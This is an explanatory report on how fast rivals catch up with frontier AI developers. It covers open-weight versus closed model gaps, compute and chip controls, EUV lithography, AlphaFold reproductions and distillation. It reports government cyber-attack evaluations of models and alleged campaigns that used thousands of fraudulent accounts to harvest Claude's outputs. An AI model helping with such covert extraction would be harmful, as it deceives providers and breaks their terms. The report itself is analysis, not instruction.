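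In the first test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. In the second test, the models attacked simulated computer networks. One was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier.

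AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It gives the simulated networks less weight because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the narrowing doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

For the newer GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months on a cyber version of its index in October 2026. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, which could mean that the frontier had pulled further ahead in the meantime, but the two organizations used different tests. Z.ai's launch figures were much more favorable. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both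 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third behind those two among the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, which requires working attacks. Moonshot had also chosen benchmarks that favored Kimi K3.

The main estimates are:

| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models on the ECI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | The same, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
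| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release and on December 3, 2026 | 2 and 3 |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, at release | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall and on cyber tasks | 6 and 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

A reasonable estimate of the gap in general ability is four to eight months. The true figure is probably in the upper half of that range, because the known errors mostly make the gap look too small. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Epoch AI, for example, counts o3 as part of the frontier from its release, 117 days after OpenAI announced it, so a later model that matched o3 would look almost four months closer than if the count had started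 at the announcement. Epoch AI adds that it can't score the strongest models that companies withhold from the public.

However, the gap can overstate how long rivals take to copy a model, because it partly depends on which companies publish weights, and those companies may keep their best models closed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored about nine points below GPT-5, which it released two days later. That difference doesn't measure copying time, since OpenAI made both models. Alibaba also keeps its best models closed and publishes the weights of other models.

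### Seven weeks at the top

Closed developers copy each other faster than open-weight developers copy them. GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

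That count includes models that overtook an earlier model from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead in March 2026, for example, and OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. The lead also often passed between companies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed two-week-old models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then led for just two weeks before GPT-5.4 Pro passed it. The margins were around one point, smaller than the error in the scores, so the order is uncertain. It would be fairer to say that the three companies were level for most of that period.

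Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If copying were all that mattered, a Chinese company only months behind should sometimes have gotten lucky and passed the leader, as American companies regularly pass one another.

### A tenth of the compute

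The most likely reason for the gap is compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Anson Ho of Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the difference by using theirs better.

Ho's main point is that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more. If both companies adopt a method that doubles what they get from each chip, a tenfold gap between them stays tenfold. Ho considers three ways a follower might catch up: inventing better methods before the frontier companies do, copying their methods, and training on their models' outputs. Only inventing better methods could put a follower ahead, and richer companies have the advantage there because they can afford more experiments, which use most of an AI company's compute, rather than the final training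 run.

Spillovers go both ways. When DeepSeek publishes a method, OpenAI can use it too, with more chips. Followers also still have to do their own research, since MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Ho also cites an economic finding that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms in its field raise their research spending by 10 percent. He admits that this isn't directly comparable, but the effect doesn't look large enough to replace nine-tenths of a company's chips. Training on a rival's outputs is the only spillover that seems to him to clearly favor the poorer side, and he guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold without closing it.

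Epoch's estimates of training compute mostly support him. The one open-weight model that caught the frontier, Llama 3.1 405B, came from Meta, which had plenty of chips. Epoch estimates that Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the 2.7 × 10²⁵ it estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model it tied with in mid-2024. But compute alone isn't enough. Epoch's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is several times its estimate for GPT-5, and Grok 4 scored lower.

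Although compute matters, followers don't fall further and further behind, seemingly because reaching a given capability level takes less and less of it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates how fast this requirement fell. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and the paper's preferred weighting gave about 60. Its forecast for the following year was a factor of about 20, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. An earlier, widely cited estimate was only about 3 a year, but it covered pre-training alone and ended in 2023.

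We can turn this into a rough prediction of the lag. If the leader used *r* times the follower's compute, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, the follower can reach the leader's level after

*t* = log *r* / log *g* years.

With *r* = 10, that gives a gap of about ten months if *g* is 16, nine months if it is 20 and seven if it is 60. At the older rate of 3, the gap would be two years. The measured gaps are similar or somewhat shorter, which makes sense because the follower's budget grows while it waits. Kimi K2.5 is a typical case. Moonshot used about a tenth of the compute that Epoch guesses OpenAI used for GPT-5, and came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI a little under six months later.

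The agreement is partly circular, since models by followers like DeepSeek presumably helped to set the falling requirement. The formula also covers only the final training run. But it explains why followers can stay close for years without overtaking the leader. By the time matching the old frontier costs a tenth as much, the leader has spent its full budget on the next one, using the same cheaper methods.

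### Chip controls and the claim of nine months

The formula also suggests that chip controls would delay a rival only briefly. If a restriction halved the rival's compute, widening the gap from tenfold to twentyfold, the lag would grow by just under three months when *g* is 20.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centers elsewhere in Asia. In autumn 2026 the Department of Commerce tightened the rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai delayed its releases because it had lost access to chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centers in the region now have spare capacity. The article suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, partly because American developers have new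 defenses against distillation. Mozilla's September estimate for open-weight models was three to six months.

The nine-month figure is best treated as a guess. The article doesn't identify who calculated it, and much of its evidence is that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an Artificial Analysis index that had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse. Raschka still had Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months behind in December, using another Artificial Analysis index whose scores stay comparable over time.

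Claude Fable 5.2, however, scored 368 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337, a difference of 31. Kimi was 14 points ahead of Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka counts as about three months of progress. At that pace, Moonshot would need more than six months to reach 368, so its forward-looking gap would be about twice its backward-looking one.

Ho had expected something similar in April. He thought the compute gap between the United States and China had changed little so far, which would explain the steady lag, but that American companies' huge new data centers could widen the compute gap for two or three years. He also quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai, who said publicly that the gap might be growing. Beyond that, Ho considered the outcome uncertain because it depended on smuggling, rental rules and how fast China learns to make its own chips.

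DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which means rewriting software it had built for Nvidia's. Huawei's chips are still well behind. Tom's Hardware lists 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, and 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The Huawei chip also has half the memory and reads it about a fifth as fast. Huawei can partly compensate by connecting many more chips, if Chinese factories can make enough of them.

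### The machine China is still trying to copy

Chinese factories can't easily print the finest patterns on chips because they lack extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. These machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, about a fourteenth of the wavelength that the previous generation used. They make the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Because air and glass absorb this light, the machines keep its whole path in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors that the German company Zeiss polishes almost to the smoothness of single atoms.

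ASML had an early prototype of its EUV machine in 2001, but chipmakers didn't use the machines in mass production until about 2019. ASML's old rival Nikon built experimental EUV machines and gave up. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China, so Chinese engineers can't buy one and take it apart, as many of the imitators in Mansfield's studies could with a rival's product.

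Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype EUV lithography machine early that year. It produced EUV light but no working chips. The government wanted chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chips in 2030 would come 11 years after ASML's customers began mass production with EUV, a longer delay than any of BASF's main rivals had in following it into ammonia production.

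The Chinese team has known for years that EUV works, and the patents and physics are public. As with ammonia, the hard part is getting the inputs and building the machine. The mirrors, the laser and the tin source each come from firms that spent decades on one component, and a fault in any of them stops the machine. Until someone in China masters them all, Chinese chipmakers have to print fine patterns with ASML's older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

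## AlphaFold: copying from published methods

AlphaFold, the protein structure prediction system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, has been far easier to copy than EUV machines. Small teams working mainly from descriptions twice reproduced most or all of its accuracy within months. DeepMind disclosed a different amount each time, so the two episodes give a rough test of how much disclosure speeds up copying.

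### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the sequence of amino acids, but measuring the shape takes slow, difficult experiments. A program that predicts the shape from the sequence can save much of this work. Biologists deposit the shapes they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

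Every two years, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) gives competitors protein sequences whose shapes aren't yet public, then compares their predictions with the measured shapes. Copying is therefore easier to study here than with language models, because everybody predicts the same proteins, nobody can train on the answers, and the scores have a physical meaning. Copies released between contests are often harder to compare, since their developers may test them on proteins whose shapes are already public.

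### AlphaFold 2: a talk and a near copy

AlphaFold 2 won the CASP contest of 2020 by a wide margin, and the organizers announced the result on November 30. DeepMind didn't publish its method for another seven and a half months, but it outlined the system at the contest's conference. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they learned there:

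- The network started from raw lists of related sequences, mostly from other species, rather than from statistics computed from them. Amino acids that change together over evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.
- It used attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate any two positions, however far apart they are on the chain.
- It worked on the sequences and on a map of distances between amino acids in parallel, passing information back and forth.
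- A final stage adjusted the positions of the atoms directly.
- Training adjusted every part of the network at once, according to the error in the final shape.

According to Epoch AI, the team didn't know the detailed design, the formulas that scored errors during training, or DeepMind's training techniques. Baek, a researcher at the University of Washington, and her colleagues therefore tried many ways of passing information between parts of the network. They built a network with two tracks like DeepMind's, then added a third track that worked on three-dimensional positions throughout, whereas AlphaFold 2 left them to the end. They named it RoseTTAFold.

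RoseTTAFold entered CAMEO, a continuous blind test of prediction servers, on May 15, 2021, five and a half months after the CASP result. Over the next five weeks it beat every other server on 69 medium and hard proteins, though AlphaFold 2 wasn't among them. The team published its paper on July 15, the same day as DeepMind's.

On the 2020 contest proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged a TM-score of 80.3 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2, by Epoch AI's reading of a chart. A score of 100 means that the predicted shape matches the measured one exactly. The RoseTTAFold team trained on 64 chips for four weeks, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations, compared with 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2.

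Computing power may explain some of the ten-point difference. The team's chips had too little memory for large proteins, so the team trained on fragments totaling 260 amino acids. DeepMind reported spending days on several chips to make a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed an hour and a half of database searches and then about ten minutes on one chip for a protein of under 400 amino acids.

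RoseTTAFold was a weaker copy of AlphaFold, but it was still useful. Baek and colleagues used its predictions to solve four sets of X-ray measurements that researchers had been unable to turn into structures. Their earlier program, trRosetta, had failed on all four.

That earlier program had also placed second in the 2020 contest. The team that came close to matching AlphaFold was therefore the one with the most relevant experience, as Mansfield's studies of firms would suggest. A less experienced team with the same five hints would probably have taken longer.

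### What the code added

DeepMind published its paper along with the code and parameters needed to run AlphaFold 2. Anyone with a suitable computer could now use the original, so most people no longer needed a copy. About a year later, the Chinese company Baidu released *HelixFold* (2022), mainly to make AlphaFold 2 cheaper and easier to run.

DeepMind had withheld the code for training AlphaFold 2 and some of the training data. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenFold* that DeepMind retrained the model on protein complexes to predict how several proteins fit together, and that until recently nobody else could do the same. Withholding the training code let DeepMind keep part of its lead in later models even though it had released AlphaFold 2.

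The OpenFold team rebuilt the missing parts. It copied AlphaFold 2's calculations so exactly that each program could run with the other's parameters. The team could therefore check its work in a way RoseTTAFold's developers could not. The published paper, though careful, differed from DeepMind's code in places, and according to OpenFold's documentation, the team followed the code there.

The team was still training OpenFold during much of the 2022 contest, so the full copy took roughly a year from the release of the code. *OpenProteinSet*, which describes the rebuilt training data, reports that OpenFold averaged 73.8 on 90 protein segments from that contest and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, on another 100-point accuracy scale. The margin of error was about five points either way, so the two were level. But OpenFold was not fully independent of AlphaFold 2, which had trained partly on its own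 predictions. Reproducing that step from scratch was too expensive, so the OpenFold team used DeepMind's parameters to generate about 270,000 of the training structures.

Ahdritz and colleagues also found that the method needed little computing or data to work well. OpenFold reached about 90 percent of its final accuracy after 1,500 of roughly 50,000 hours of chip time. Trained on only 1,000 protein chains, less than 1 percent of the data, it scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest with a median of 0.62 after training on more than 100,000 chains. The two scores come from different test proteins, but the comparison suggests that the new method mattered far more than the amount of data.

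Protein prediction before 2020 resembled the chainless bicycle. Rivals had the data and could afford the chips but lacked a design. Knowing the design helps most in such a field, because a rival can test an idea in days.

### AlphaFold 3: pseudocode without code

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, May 8, 2024) described a model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The University of Washington group had developed a general model with the same goal, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, at about the same time, but AlphaFold 3 was far more accurate at placing small molecules.

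The paper's supplement contained pseudocode (step-by-step instructions that a programmer can turn into a working program), diagrams and training settings, much more than BASF had put in its ammonia patents. All the scientific data came from public sources. But DeepMind released neither the code nor the parameters. Scientists could use the model only through a free website, and only for noncommercial work. Scientists criticized these restrictions, according to MIT Jameel Clinic, a research center for AI in medicine. The restrictions also gave drug companies, which had the most obvious use for the model, a reason to want a copy.

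Four followed within about eight months:

| Date | System | Developer | Time after AlphaFold 3 | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 30, 2024 | HelixFold3 | Baidu | 114 days | Similar on small molecules, DNA and RNA; behind on protein complexes |
| September 2024 | Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | 4 months | Similar |
| November 20, 2024 | Boltz-1 | MIT | 196 days | Similar |
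| January 2025 | Protenix | ByteDance | 8 months | Presented as a comprehensive reproduction |

Much of this evidence comes from the developers' own tests. The HelixFold3 entry is based on *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (2024). The Chai-1 entry relies on a summary by the bioinformatics site CBIRT, which reports that Boltz-1 performed about as well as Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3.

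Comparisons between AlphaFold 3 and its copies also depend on how many times each model is run. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's predictions of how antibodies bind to their targets kept improving as they ran the model from more random starting points, up to 1,000, and chose the prediction it rated highest. A copy that matches AlphaFold 3 when both use five starting points might not match it when both use 1,000.

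Boltz-1's developers left the clearest record of how they worked. Two graduate students led its development, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) write in *Boltz-1* that they first reproduced the model described in the supplement, then tested changes on a smaller version.

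Some of those changes corrected the published instructions. In one part of the network, the pseudocode left out the usual step of adding each layer's input to its output, an omission that can make training harder. In another part, reordering the operations let new information reach the next stage sooner. Another group trying to reproduce AlphaFold 3 noticed much the same thing independently. Wohlwend and colleagues suspect that some of the differences were reporting mistakes in DeepMind's paper. If so, DeepMind's own program probably did not contain these errors, and each imitator had to find them for itself.

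The Boltz-1 team also fixed a subtler problem. AlphaFold 3 produces a structure by starting with atoms in random positions and moving them toward its best guess in many small steps. During training, the scoring procedure rotates the true structure to match the prediction, so the model is not penalized for predicting the right shape in the wrong orientation. But when the program later blends a correct but rotated guess with the current positions, the result can be badly distorted. The team lined up the two sets of positions before each blend.

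Wohlwend and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time to train as their model, Boltz-1. They attribute some of the difference to their improvements, though they lacked the resources to test each one at full size.

The teams copying AlphaFold 3 also benefited from the earlier copying of AlphaFold 2. Boltz-1's training data included about 270,000 structures released by the OpenFold project, so DeepMind's openness in 2021 helped others copy AlphaFold 3, which it guarded more closely in 2024. In late November, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) announced that DeepMind had released the code for running AlphaFold 3, but three of the four copies were already public. The license still excluded commercial use, as Elofsson notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*.

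### What each degree of disclosure was worth

| What DeepMind disclosed | Copy | Time after disclosure | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline in a talk | RoseTTAFold | 5½ to 7½ months | About 10 points lower |
| Paper with pseudocode, plus a website | HelixFold3, Boltz-1 | 4 to 6½ months | Close to level |
| Paper, code and parameters | OpenFold | About a year | Level |

A better measure of disclosure's effect than copying speed is how long outsiders waited before they could run an equally good system themselves. They didn't wait at all when they had the code, and they waited roughly four to six months when they had only pseudocode. Copying speed alone misleadingly suggests that disclosure did little, since the slowest copy, OpenFold, followed the fullest disclosure. The OpenFold team had no reason to hurry because everyone could already download an equivalent system.

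Nobody knows how long rivals would have needed to match AlphaFold 2 from only an outline of its method, because DeepMind published the method itself on the day RoseTTAFold's paper came out. Seven months had been enough to get most of the way, but the last ten points might have taken another few months or several years. For a front-runner that wants to protect its lead, this is the most important figure, since a company can't easily sell or demonstrate a system without revealing at least an outline.

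The pseudocode seems to have helped rivals more than the similar waiting times suggest, because the copies of AlphaFold 3 came much closer to the original. But teams copying in 2024 also had better tools and more practice than those in 2021. Baidu, for example, had already rebuilt AlphaFold 2. With only two cases, we can't separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of better tools and experience.

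In both cases, imitators could also easily get the data and computing power they needed. Public archives supplied the training data, whereas developers of frontier language models often have to buy or produce theirs. Training also took relatively little computation. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used nearly 3,000 times as many operations to train R1 as the University of Washington team used for RoseTTAFold. Two graduate students could lead a project to match AlphaFold 3, but they wouldn't have the chips to train a frontier language model even if they had an equally complete description of it. The AlphaFold lags therefore mostly reflect how long it takes to understand and debug a method when the inputs are easy to get.

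### Beyond AlphaFold 3

The imitators have since gone beyond reproducing AlphaFold. Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. In December 2025, Zhou, Lu and colleagues described a larger model from ByteDance in *SeedFold* and cited at least five other recent systems for predicting complexes. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) lists further open projects from 2026, including a new version of Protenix and a drug discovery engine from Aureka Research.

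Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that developed AlphaFold 3 with Google DeepMind, has become more secretive. In February 2026 it reported that its new Drug Design Engine was much more accurate than AlphaFold 3 on difficult tests, but it didn't explain how the system works. Unlike AlphaFold 3, the engine has no public website where rivals can try it on proteins of their choice. This makes it hard to tell whether any open project has matched it, and the developers of those projects know less about its design than Baek's team knew about AlphaFold 2.

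## Distillation: training on a rival's model outputs

Outsiders can't try Isomorphic Labs' drug design engine, so they can learn little from it. The developers of leading language models, however, earn much of their money by letting people use their models, so a rival can collect the answers and train its own model on them. This is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It lets the rival partly skip learning how something is done, because the rival can train on examples of the results. The examples also replace some of the training data it would otherwise have to buy or write.

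### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google introduced the term "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to transfer the skill of a large, expensive network, the *teacher*, to a smaller one, the *student*.

A language model continues a text by giving every possible next fragment a probability and then picking one. Suppose the text so far is "She put the cup on the". The teacher gives "table" 60 percent, "shelf" 30 percent and "floor" 10 percent, while the student gives them 40, 20 and 40 percent. The developer measures the mismatch as

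*D* = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. Here *D* is 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23. It reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Training pushes the student's score for each word up or down in proportion to *p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ, so the push is +0.2 for "table", +0.1 for "shelf" and −0.3 for "floor".

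The teacher's small probabilities are useful too. A network that reads handwritten digits may be sure that an image shows a 2, but give a slightly higher probability to 3 than to 7 because this 2 looks a bit like a 3. Hinton's team made these differences easier to learn from by dividing the teacher's scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If three digits have scores of 10, 5 and 2, their probabilities are normally 99.3, 0.7 and 0.03 percent. With *T* set to 5, they become 64, 23 and 13 percent.

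A small network trained only on the correct labels made 146 errors on 10,000 test images of digits. When it was also trained to match the teacher network's probabilities, it made 74, close to the teacher's 67. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. After they adjusted one parameter, the student network still recognized all but 14 of the 1,010 threes in the test, although it had learned about threes only from the teacher's probabilities for other digits.

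### Learning from written answers

Companies that sell access to closed models rarely reveal all these probabilities, so a rival usually has only the text. If the teacher writes "table", the student trains as if "table" had a probability of 100 percent. The push is now +0.6 for "table", −0.2 for "shelf" and −0.4 for "floor". This lowers the student's probability for "shelf", which was already too low.

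The error averages out over many examples. If the teacher completes the sentence ten times and writes "table" six times, "shelf" three times and "floor" once, the average push is +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3, as before. Written answers can therefore convey the same information, but the student needs more of them. Ho, of Epoch AI, notes that only the first form is strictly distillation, though people now use the word for both.

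Long answers make up for some of the lost information. Suppose a teacher model multiplies 17 by 24. A student trained only on the answer, 408, learns one fact. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408, the student practices a procedure that also works for 17 × 26. This is why a reasoning model's chain of thought is valuable training data.

### From copied style to copied reasoning

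Early attempts to distill chatbots looked more successful than they were. In March 2023 a Stanford team trained a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600, and many people took it as a sign that anyone could copy ChatGPT cheaply. Two months later, Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested the idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million word fragments of ChatGPT's output.

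Human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitators' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of facts, general knowledge and programming, the imitators closed little or none of the gap. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not its knowledge. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help and sometimes made factual accuracy worse, whereas starting from a larger base model helped a lot. Models trained just on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in a particular test did improve, but only on that kind of question.

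By 2025 the base models were much better, and teacher models wrote out their reasoning. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 worked examples, roughly 4 billion word fragments by Ho's estimate. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Parameters used per fragment | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
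| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student scored within about seven points of R1 on AIME, but it is not as small as it seems, because it uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1 does. The smallest student lost most of the teacher's ability on hard problems, and its GPQA score was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

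DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, without any of R1's answers. After more than 10,000 steps, it solved 47.0 percent of the AIME problems, 26 points less than the student of the same size. Alibaba later did much better with reinforcement learning at that size, but for a developer with little compute, training on R1's answers was clearly the less demanding way to start.

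Academic teams needed far fewer examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported in the second part of their *O1 Replication Journey* that they had trained a 72-billion-parameter math model on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. The model narrowly beat o1-preview on AIME. The researchers warned that laboratories relying on this shortcut would be limited by the models they copied and might never learn the underlying methods.

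In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 questions, paired with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. They chose the questions from about 59,000 for difficulty and variety. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0 percent. The score reached 56.7 percent when the researchers made the model keep thinking after it tried to stop.

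| Project | Teacher | Student's parameters | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *O1 Replication Journey*, part 2 | o1 | 72 billion | Tens of thousands | Slightly above o1-preview |
| Sky-T1, Berkeley | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 32 billion | 17,000 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek's largest Qwen student | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 billion | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| *s1* | Gemini | 32 billion | 1,000 | 56.7 |

A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the model in *s1* probably had most of the skill already and learned to use it by working longer and checking itself. It still did much worse than o1-preview on GPQA, scoring 59.6 percent against 73.3 percent, because those questions need more scientific knowledge. The 2023 finding still holds in part, since a student model can quickly pick up a way of working, but its knowledge depends mostly on its base model.

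### Newer experiments

In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Etash Guha and colleagues ran more than a thousand experiments to find out which examples make the best training data. They settled on 1.2 million examples, and a student model of only 7 billion parameters trained on them solved 53 percent of the 2025 AIME problems. Training on QwQ-32B's answers produced better students than training on R1's, although R1 scored higher on several tests.

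The 2025 *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a more powerful method called *on-policy distillation*, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives probabilities for every fragment the student wrote. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes, whereas ordinary distillation trains it on answers it might never have attempted. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 55.0 percent of the 2024 AIME problems after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised that to 67.6 percent and took almost 18,000 hours of chip time. On-policy distillation, applied to the same distilled model instead, raised the score to 74.4 percent in about 1,800 hours.

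Outsiders can't easily use this method on a closed model, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher didn't write, but they can use it on any open-weight model. A company that publishes its weights therefore gives rivals a better teacher than a company that only sells access to an equally capable model.

Distillation can reduce the data needed to train a model with broad abilities. One example is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Epoch AI's Ho reports that it beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many word fragments. He treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because distillation was only one part of how the developers trained the model.

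### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. The company said it had traced the accounts through technical records and, in some cases, confirmed its conclusions with other companies that had seen the same activity.

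In September Anthropic made larger claims and named seven Chinese developers. The table combines its February figures with figures from the September report, as given in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
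| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure given |
| Alibaba | | over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai | | over 3.4 million, June and July |

The other two were Xiaomi and SenseTime. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, and Anthropic believes the company used them to improve its Qwen models. Infobae adds that Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to help build its training software and research model design, which is closer to getting an engineer's help than to training on a rival's outputs.

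The companies mostly sought help with reasoning, programming and tasks in which a model uses software tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which would let DeepSeek use the grades to train a model by reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's account of MiniMax's distillation campaign gives a rare measurement of how quickly a rival can react. Anthropic noticed the campaign while MiniMax was still training its next model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that version within 24 hours. If this is right, MiniMax took no more than a day to learn of the better model and start collecting data from it. It still had to train on the data and test the result.

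OpenAI had made similar accusations earlier. In January 2025, days after R1's release, it told the Financial Times that it had some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. It repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee on China.

These companies sell the models, and Anthropic openly supports limits on chip exports to China, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They have published summaries of their evidence but not the records themselves. There is some independent evidence, but it is weak. Epoch AI's Ho describes analysts who compare the words that different models overuse, a habit that student models pick up from their teachers. Their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this, partly because he has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained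 on DeepSeek's outputs.

### Replies and government action

None of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded to the company or the press when TechInformed covered the story. DeepSeek had already denied, in its R1 paper, that it deliberately trained on text generated by OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories dispute that distillation explains their progress.

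The Chinese government also rejected the claims and promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. This shows that American developers learn from Chinese models too, though Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so its use here is not the covert collection that Anthropic alleges.

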